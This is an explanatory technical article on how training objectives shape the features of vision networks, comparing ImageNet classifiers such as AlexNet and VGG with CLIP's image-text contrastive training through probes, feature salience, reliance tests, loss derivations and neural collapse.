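# How the training objective shapes the features of vision networks: image classification compared with image-text matching

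## The networks, their training data and the terms used

A vision network computes a list of numbers from the pixels of an image. Engineers choose its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its arithmetic operations, and start with random weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a quantity called the objective, or loss. The objective defines what counts as a correct output. For AlexNet (2012) and VGG (2014), the correct output for a photograph was one of 1,000 class labels from the ImageNet dataset. For CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, it was the caption that accompanied the image on the web.

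AlexNet and CLIP differ not only in training objective but also in their use of text, training images, scale and architecture. Comparing the two networks is therefore not enough to tell which of these caused a difference in their features.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy. Training "on ImageNet" usually means training on a smaller set drawn from it for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built this set. They picked 1,000 WordNet entries, none of which is an ancestor of another, queried image search engines with each entry's synonyms in several languages, and paid crowd workers to check the results. The 2012 version, whose class list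 stayed the same in later years, has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing.

Dogs take up a large part of the list. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list now has 120 breeds. It has no general class for dogs, because no class may include another. A network therefore has to distinguish a whippet from related breeds, since recognising it only as a dog does not count as correct.

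Each ImageNet image has one label. Crowd workers saw a candidate image with the definition of one class and answered whether the image contained it, but were not asked what else it contained. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the validation images with trained annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that 33.3% of the images contain objects from several classes. For example, one photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. All of these are ImageNet classes, but each counts as a wrong answer under the original label. About 12% of the original labels are incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no ImageNet object.

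Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Stricter checking probably explains most of the difference from Volkov's count. Volkov's annotators rewrote class definitions before they began, and they traced one photo of a "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that the snake was a sidewinder. Their count doesn't directly measure errors in the training images. But the one-label rule applies to both sets, and Volkov and colleagues note that the label often reflects the search query that retrieved the picture rather than the most prominent thing in it.

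### AlexNet and VGG

Both networks are convolutional. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate the basic operation with a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, in which each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Repeating this across the image gives a grid of numbers, called a channel, that maps where the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer ordinarily spans all of them.

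A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each input number and does not preserve the image's spatial layout. Max-pooling has no weights. It shrinks a channel by keeping only the largest value in each small window, which retains the presence of a pattern but not its exact position.

AlexNet has eight layers with weights. As Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, set it out, an image of 224 × 224 pixels passes through these stages:

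- a convolutional layer with 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time, then max-pooling
- a convolutional layer with 256 filters of 5 × 5, then max-pooling
- three convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters, with 384, 384 and 256 channels, then max-pooling
- two fully connected layers of 4,096 numbers each
- a fully connected layer of 1,000 numbers, one score per class

After every layer but the last, the network sets negative values to zero. A final softmax step turns the 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to one, used as probabilities. The network has about 60 million weights. Graphics cards of the time had too little memory for a network this size, so the designers split it over two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. In the 2012 competition, they averaged the predictions of seven such networks. The correct label was missing from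 the top five predictions for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) studied the effect of depth alone in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The two most widely used versions, VGG-16 and VGG-19, use only 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks of two, two, three, three and three layers. The blocks have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, and max-pooling after each block halves the width and height, from 224 down to 7. The network ends with the same three fully connected layers as AlexNet. VGG-19 has four convolutional layers instead of three in each of the last three blocks.

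Three 3 × 3 layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 area of their input as a single 7 × 7 layer, but with C channels going in and out they need 27C² weights instead of 49C². They also apply the zeroing step three times instead of once. VGG-16 still has 138 million weights, about 103 million of them in the first fully connected layer. Simonyan and Zisserman published the weights of their two best networks, so other researchers could examine them.

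### CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a vector, a list of numbers, and both vectors have the same length, so that an image and a sentence become points in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, measured closeness in that space by cosine similarity:

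cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. During training, the encoders processed 32,768 image-caption pairs at a time, and each weight update raised the similarity of true pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones. Training used no list of classes.

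OpenAI trained eight versions of CLIP. In five, the image encoder is a ResNet, a kind of convolutional network. In the other three, it is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and passes information between all of them. The text encoder is a transformer in all eight.

The 400 million pairs came from the web. To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and every WordNet entry not already on the list. CLIP's training set is far broader than ImageNet, but it is not independent of ImageNet's vocabulary, because ImageNet's classes are also WordNet entries.

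### Zero-shot classification

An ImageNet classifier can only assign classes from its training list, whereas CLIP can sort images into any named classes without further training. For example, to classify a photograph of a boxer when the options are boxer, beagle and pug, the user writes each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and each sentence's vector. It then multiplies the similarities by a scale learned in training and capped at 100. If the similarities are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20 and the scale is 100, the scores are 27, 24 and 20. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.1%, so CLIP classifies the photograph as a boxer.

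The wording of the text affects CLIP's accuracy, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Putting the class name into "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the text vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. "Zero-shot" refers only to the absence of those labelled examples, since CLIP's 400 million training pairs very likely included captioned pictures of boxers.

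### CLIP-type models in 2026

*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes training two encoders on image-text pairs as now the dominant way to obtain reusable visual representations. Nearly all of the resulting image encoders are vision transformers. The families in use include Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Often only the image encoder is used after training. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026), for example, discards the text encoders of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder and compares product photographs by their image vectors.

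Image-text networks are most widely used as the visual input stage of language models. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired each of 70 encoders with three language models and ranked the 210 combinations. SigLIP 2 and the MetaCLIP families filled most of the top places, while OpenAI's 2021 CLIP ranked no higher than 25th. Some language models do not use a pretrained image-text network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an image encoder trained from scratch together with the language model, and some recent models have no separate encoder.

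SigLIP 2 is also a less pure case of image-text matching than CLIP. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2's training adds self-distillation, in which the network learns to reproduce the outputs of another version of itself, and predicting masked parts of the image. A property of SigLIP 2 may therefore come from either addition rather than from image-text matching.

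### What differs besides the loss

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | CLIP, largest vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct output | one of 1,000 labels | one of 1,000 labels | the image's own caption |
| Text in training | none | none | web captions |
| Training images | 1.2 million | 1.3 million | 400 million |
| Passes through them | about 90 | 74 | 32 |
| Images processed in all | about 110 million | about 95 million | about 12.8 billion |
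| Image network | 5 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | vision transformer |
| Random changes to training images | crops, mirroring, colour shifts | crops, mirroring, colour shifts | crops |
| Training time | 5 to 6 days on 2 graphics cards | 2 to 3 weeks on 4 | 12 days on 256 |

As the row on random changes shows, AlexNet was trained to give the same label to a photograph, its mirror image and a copy with shifted colours. CLIP's training included neither mirroring nor colour shifts. If CLIP turns out to be more sensitive to colour, or better at reading lettering, the captions and the lack of these changes are both possible causes.

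Architecture is the easiest factor to control for, at least roughly, because one version of CLIP has an image encoder based on ResNet-50 and some ImageNet classifiers have nearly the same design. The effect of text is harder to isolate because captions come with their own images, so switching from labels to captions usually changes the training images too.

Radford and colleagues similarly warned about one of their own results. An earlier system, Visual N-Grams, had reached 11.5% on ImageNet without labelled examples, against CLIP's 76.2%. But CLIP used ten times the data, nearly a hundred times the computation per prediction, probably over a thousand times the computation in training, and a type of architecture that did not exist when Visual N-Grams appeared. They then trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the dataset used for Visual N-Grams, and it matched the older result within a day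 on a single graphics card. The two systems then shared the same training data but still differed in both loss and network.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) conclude that published multimodal models differ in too many ways at once for comparisons among them to isolate a cause, so they train all their own models from scratch on the same data. Attributing a difference to the loss requires experiments like these, which change one factor at a time.

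### Representations, units, directions and linear probes

A representation, or embedding, is the vector that a network computes for an image at a given layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues examined AlexNet's last layer before the class scores, which represents each image as 4,096 numbers. For a few test photographs, they found the training images with the nearest vectors. The nearest images to a dog were other dogs, and the nearest to an elephant were other elephants, even though their poses varied and their pixels hardly matched.

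A unit is one coordinate of such a vector; many authors call it a neuron. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, so the last block of VGG-16 has 512 units, each with a value at every position of a 14 × 14 grid. A direction assigns a weight to every coordinate, and an image's value along it is the weighted sum. A unit is the special case with a weight of one on a single coordinate and zero on the rest. Each of AlexNet's 1,000 class scores is a weighted sum over the 4,096 numbers (plus a constant), so the final layer amounts to 1,000 directions learned from labels. In zero-shot classification, the text vectors are used as the directions. For example, the text encoder produces a direction in CLIP's shared space from "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." without labelled photographs.

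A linear probe finds such directions from examples. The researcher freezes the network, computes the vector of each image in a labelled collection, and fits a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the labels from the vectors. The classifier's accuracy on images not used to fit it measures how well a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover the labels. Because only the classifier is trained, the same test works on AlexNet, VGG and CLIP.

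Probes and zero-shot classification can give quite different results for the same model. On most of the 27 datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower than a linear probe on CLIP's own image vectors. The vectors held information about the classes that matching images to class names missed, so a low zero-shot score is weak evidence that a representation lacks that information. A probe learns from labels that the network never had, and a high probe score shows that the vectors contain the information but not whether the network's own output depends on it.

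## What it means for a network to have a feature

When researchers write that a network "has" or "represents" a feature, they may mean any of three claims:

- **Decodable:** a simple readout, usually a linear probe, can recover the feature from the network's vectors.
- **Salient:** the feature accounts for much of the distance between images in the representation.
- **Relied on:** removing or altering the feature changes the network's output.

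The background of a bird photograph is a good test case. Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographed birds onto separate photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds have a background that matches their type, so a network that classified only the background would be right 95% of the time on that set.

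A feature can be decodable and highly salient without the network relying on it, as a made-up representation with two numbers per photograph shows. The first number is +3 for water and −3 for land, and the second is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe recovers both features perfectly. The background accounts for 90% of the variance (9 out of 9 + 1) and the bird for 10%. If the final layer uses only the second number as its score for "waterbird", changing the background has no effect on the output, so the network does not rely on the background. If the final layer uses only the first number, the network relies entirely on the background, yet the probe accuracies and variance shares are the same.

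### Decodability

A linear probe fitted to predict whether a photograph's background is land or water can score well by detecting the bird instead, if most waterbirds in the photographs used to fit it are on water. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore separates weak decodability, which is accuracy on new examples of the same kind, from strong decodability, which requires the same probe to remain accurate after a deliberate change to the input. For Waterbirds, the stronger test would be to move each bird to the other background. A probe may also memorise its examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task with random labels. Even when a probe scores low, the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

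Some probes succeed even on a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this with 100,000 synthetic images. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and tilted by up to 45 degrees. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently of it, then fitted probes for all three. With seven classes per property, guessing gives 14.3% accuracy.

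Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Probes recovered shape less accurately and texture least accurately, but both above chance. They also used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. From the same layer, probes identified the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, compared with a chance level of 4.3%.

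Training made the property named in the labels more decodable, unless its decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other properties became less decodable than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. A successful colour probe on a trained network is therefore evidence that training produced the colour feature only if the probe does better than it does on the same architecture with random weights. In this experiment, however, AlexNet's two fully connected layers of 4,096 units were reduced to 29 units each, and Hermann and Lampinen left open how the width affects the result.

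Probes can also target properties much simpler than objects. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested how well linear probes recover an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark water, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as the edges of feathers. They converted 10,000 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, computed the share of each image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands, and fitted one probe per band on 80% of the images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values on the remaining images. The table gives the average score across all bands for two versions of CLIP and for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text.

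| | Patch input layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Output vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

In all three networks, spatial frequencies are most decodable about halfway through. CLIP's final step multiplies the last layer's vector by a learned matrix to map it into the space shared with text. In the larger model, this also shortens the vector from 1,024 numbers to 768. Kitessa and Zhao compared this step with 20 random projections to the same length and found almost no difference in any frequency band. If matching captions makes spatial detail less decodable in CLIP, it does so before this step.

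DINOv2 shows a larger drop at the output, which Kitessa and Zhao attribute to how it pools information. But they averaged all patches to get its last-layer vector and took its output vector from a separate summary token, whereas for CLIP they took both vectors from the summary token. DINOv2's drop therefore compares two readouts of the same layer, so it is weak evidence about training with or without text. The study also converted the images to greyscale, so it can't support conclusions about colour, and it did not test whether the networks rely on the frequencies that the probes recover.

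### Salience

A probe predicts the feature from the vector. The salience test predicts the vector from the feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, write φ(x) for the network's vector for image x, with the average vector subtracted, and f(x) for the feature's value. They fit the matrix W that brings W f(x) as close as possible to φ(x), and compute the share of variance explained:

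R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

For the bird photographs, f(x) would be +1 for water and −1 for land. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors is twice their total variance, so R² is also the feature's share of the average squared distance between images.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained small fully connected networks to output two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both with perfect accuracy on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. Each feature had one output, so the gap does not reflect a difference in their importance to the task.

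A method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance can miss such a feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions in one network, its output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than guessing for the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better. They also checked that the network relied on the hard feature's small share of the variance. Moving the vectors along that feature's direction flipped the network's answers for the hard feature and left its answers for the easy one unchanged. This took a smaller push than flipping the answers for the easy feature.

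Salience also depends on training order, how common a feature is, and architecture. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape at once. Colour was the most salient in networks without residual connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged. In ResNets, which have them, shape was the most salient, even though colour was still the easiest to learn. With three objects in each image and a partly different task, both kinds of network gave more variance to colour and texture than to shape. AlexNet and VGG lack residual connections and all of CLIP's image encoders have them, so a difference in salience between these two groups could come from architecture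 alone.

### Reliance

Researchers test whether a network relies on a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this by editing the images in Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on images in which every bird had the matching background. They then measured its accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. Its lowest accuracy was 38.4%, so it relied heavily on the background. On birds against plain grey, the same network scored 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It could therefore classify the birds well without a background, but a real background could override the bird's effect on the output.

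Kirichenko and colleagues then took a network trained on the standard 95% set, froze everything below its last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new layer changed how much the network relied on the background, but the vectors entering that layer stayed the same. A background probe on them would therefore score the same, and the background would account for the same share of their variance.

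The other approach is to edit the network's internal activity. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this with openly released CLIP-type models in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which combine information from different patches, and the image vector is a sum that includes a contribution from every head. Gandelsman and colleagues found text descriptions that matched each head's contribution. Where the descriptions concerned places, they replaced the head's contribution with its average over many images. In one model, this raised zero-shot accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination from 47.7% to 72.9%.

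Not all of that gain comes from removing the background. Replacing ten randomly chosen heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger model, replacing the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that some internal states encode the background and others encode its association with the bird. It argues that removing whole heads mostly erases information about the background. Losing that information does no harm if the options are "landbird" and "waterbird", but the model needs it to recognise "a photo of a landbird on ocean". A claim about what a CLIP-type model relies on should therefore specify the texts it was choosing between.

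Image edits have their own problems. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. Replacing the digit with black does not necessarily stop a network from using the top half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat a blank area as evidence for a 1.

Within one network, a probe can decode information the network doesn't rely on and do poorly at decoding information it does rely on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes and copied internal vectors from one image's computation into another's. In the middle layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count poorly, yet copying that patch's vector from a two-shape image could change the network's answer for a one-shape image from 1 to 2. In the final layers,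 the probe was over 90% accurate but copying had no effect. This is partly because the network takes its answer from a summary token, and few steps remain in which a patch could influence it. The middle-layer result is more surprising, though it comes from a single network and 20 pairs of images. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap in a language model. Deleting features that mattered to both a true/false probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe.

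Editing a network's activations along a probe's direction can test whether the network relies on a feature, not just whether the feature can be decoded, but the result depends on how the probe was fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes in a toy transformer recovered the target variable, but their directions failed the intervention test. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions close to those chosen for their effect on the output.

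### When several features predict the same label

In ordinary photographs, many features predict the same label. Hermann and Lampinen reproduced this by making two properties always occur together (every triangle was red, for example), so that either was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when the two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture over shape, so the order does not carry over directly to photographs. In AlexNet, the less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

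A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In a separate experiment with strings of zeros and ones, this happened when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%. Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only in networks that relied on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues replied that such complete suppression is uncommon in practice. They trained networks on two-part images in which the upper digit perfectly predicted the label. The networks scored 0% when the digit and the lower picture disagreed, but a probe recovered the lower picture well when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. The probe failed only when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to classify than a digit. When the upper digit was wrong in 1% of training images, the probe succeeded there too. *On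 Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary training yields features about as good as those from methods designed to prevent reliance on backgrounds, and that architecture and pretraining make a large difference. The two positions are compatible, since an easy feature can prevent a network from learning a hard one if it makes the hard one unnecessary, but a few counterexamples are often enough for the network to learn both.

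Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Changing the objective from class labels to captions changes which features are predictive, but does not by itself change how easily a network can extract a blue background from the pixels.

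To vary predictiveness and availability separately, they generated inputs from a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut feature. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on it minus the ideal classifier's reliance. Linear networks showed little bias. Adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias, and more depth increased it. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the more predictive core feature. In an approximate analysis of wide two-layer networks, a linear network is equally sensitive to two equally predictive features, while a network that sets negative values to zero, as AlexNet does, is more sensitive to the more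 available one.

Making a feature larger in the image has a similar effect to amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and the network was biased towards the larger object even when that object was less predictive. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs where the bird and background didn't match fell much more steeply than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on these photographs improved when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour, so the network had relied on the background partly because it was large and coloured.

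Ordinary ImageNet training also tends to favor simple features. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 feature directions from the layer before the class scores in a ResNet-50. They rated a feature as simple if linear probes could recover it from early layers. Detectors for grass and sky were among the simplest, and detectors for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Simple features contributed no more to the class scores than complex ones after one pass through the training images, but they contributed more after 90 passes.

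## What each training loss rewards

AlexNet and VGG learned by reducing a softmax cross-entropy loss, and CLIP by reducing a symmetric contrastive loss. The two formulas are nearly the same, but the networks have to tell apart different options. An ImageNet classifier always chooses among the same 1,000 classes. CLIP chooses among the captions in the current batch, the group of image-caption pairs it processes for one weight update, so its options change with every update.

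### Softmax cross-entropy

Let x be an image's vector in the layer before the class scores (4,096 numbers in AlexNet), wₖ the final layer's weights for class k, and bₖ a constant. The score of class k, also called its logit, is zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ. If y is the correct class, the loss for that image is

L = −ln( exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) ) = −z_y + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct class, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same score has a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. In the second form, the first term rewards a high score for the correct class, and the second penalises high scores for any class, especially the highest score.

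The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. With pₖ for the softmax probability of class k, the gradient for the image's vector is

∂L/∂x = Σₖ pₖ wₖ − w_y

An update therefore pushes x towards the weights of the correct class and away from the average of all the classes' weights, with each class weighted by its current probability. If a network gives a photograph of a whippet a 30% chance of being an Italian greyhound, much of the push is away from the weights for Italian greyhound. As the probability of the correct class nears 1, the average approaches that class's weights and the push fades. Two photographs with the same label and the same scores get the same push, however different they look.

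### The symmetric contrastive loss

In a batch of N pairs, let uᵢ be the vector of image i and vᵢ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides the similarities before the softmax. The loss is

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ −ln( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) − ln( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ) ]

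The first term is the loss for picking the right caption for image i out of N captions, and the second is the loss for picking the right image for caption i out of N images. Guessing at random among the 32,768 pairs in a CLIP batch gives a loss of ln 32,768 ≈ 10.4. Radford and colleagues started the temperature τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. The learned scale in zero-shot classification is 1/τ.

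The gradient of the first term with respect to the image's vector is (1/τ)(Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ − vᵢ), where pᵢⱼ is the softmax probability of caption j given image i. This is the classifier's gradient with caption vectors in place of class weights. Gradient descent moves the image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of the wrong captions, in proportion to their current probabilities. The second term adds a similar push that depends on the image's probability given each caption.

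With a low temperature τ, the loss pushes an image away mainly from the wrong captions most similar to it. At τ = 0.1, it pushes away a wrong caption with a similarity of 0.8 about 148 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.3, since e^(0.5/0.1) = e⁵ ≈ 148. At τ = 0.01, the minimum for CLIP, a similarity gap of just 0.05 gives the same ratio.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a network to write each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a network trained to predict which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Switching from predicting words to matching images with whole captions made learning another four times more efficient. Matching is easier because the network only has to record enough about an image to tell its caption from the others in the batch.

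The training pairs also determine which images count as equivalent. All photographs of a class share the same correct label, so the classifier's loss doesn't reward telling them apart. Caption matching treats an image as equivalent to any other that its caption would fit equally well. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) also describes image-only contrastive training by which images it treats as equivalent. SimCLR, for example, treats two copies of a photograph, each with its own random crop and colour shift, as equivalent and every other photograph as different.

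A caption is usually more specific than a class label but still leaves out much of the image. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP also falls between label-trained and self-supervised networks in how strongly it memorises individual training examples.

### A worked example with two dogs

Suppose an image encoder records only "dog" for two photographs, captioned "a dog in the snow" and "a dog on the beach". This is enough for a classifier that chooses between dog and cat. If the classifier scores dog 5 higher than cat, the loss on each photograph is ln(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.0067. Recording the scene as well could reduce this loss by at most 0.0067, and only if the scene helped to separate dogs from cats. The scene would help if most of the dogs in the training set were in snow, which is how classifiers come to rely on backgrounds.

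Caption matching requires the image vectors to encode more than "dog". If they encode only that, the two vectors are identical, so each caption is equally similar to both images and each image gets a probability of one half. The caption-to-image half of the loss is therefore ln 2, or about 0.693. The image-to-caption half can't average less than ln 2, because any change to the text vectors that raises the probability of the correct caption for the first image lowers it for the second. No text encoder can bring the loss below ln 2 unless the image vectors differ.

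Now suppose the first coordinate stands for "dog" and the second for the scene. The snow photograph and its caption both get the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the beach photograph and its caption both get (0.8, −0.6). True pairs have a similarity of 1, and mismatched pairs have a similarity of 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28. Dividing the gap of 0.72 by a temperature of 0.1 gives 7.2, so the loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻⁷·²), or about 0.0007. Recording the scene has lowered the loss by almost 0.7, although nobody labelled scenes.

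That gain depends on the rest of the batch. If a photograph of a car replaces the dog on the beach, an encoder that records only the object can use (1, 0) for the remaining dog and (0, 1) for the car. The loss is then about 0.00005, so recording the snow as well could barely reduce it.

Whether the image-text loss rewards recording the scene also depends on the captions. If both dog photographs have the caption "my dog", the two text vectors are identical, and the loss can't fall below 0.693 whatever the image vectors contain, so recording the scene doesn't help reduce it. If the batch contains other pairs, recording the scene slightly raises the loss, because the vectors have a fixed length and any part used for the scene lowers the similarity to "my dog".

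Encoders tend to need more detail to match images with captions in larger batches. Suppose 1% of web images show dogs. A batch of 64 then usually contains at most one dog image, so recording "dog" often suffices to find the right caption. A batch of 32,768 contains about 328 dog images, and an encoder that records only "dog" has an average loss of at least ln 328 ≈ 5.8 on them. To reduce that loss further, it must record breeds, scenes, actions or other details the captions mention.

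A batch can also be too uniform. When both photographs show dogs, the "dog" coordinate doesn't help separate them, so the encoder with the lowest loss on this batch leaves out the dog and records only the scene. Its vectors, (0, 1) and (0, −1), have a similarity of −1, which brings the loss down to about 0.000000002.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for image-only contrastive training. If all the images being compared share certain features, every encoder that minimises the loss discards those features. The proof assumes evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of comparisons. A batch drawn at random from the web contains many things besides dogs, so the feature "dog" still helps tell the images apart.

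### Neural collapse and class separation

A classifier can lower its loss even after it gets every training image right, by widening the lead of the correct class. A lead of 5 over a single alternative gives 0.0067, and a lead of 10 gives 0.00005. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined the effect on the vectors. They trained VGG networks and two newer types, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven datasets including ImageNet, and continued long after training accuracy had passed 99.6%. In the layer before the class scores, they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

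- The vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class average.
- Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The final layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as the class average.
- The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest average.

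For 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −0.001, so the averages are almost perpendicular. In a fully collapsed network, the average for whippets is as far from the average for Italian greyhounds as from the average for fire engines, and an image of a whippet in the snow has the same feature vector as an image of a whippet on the beach.

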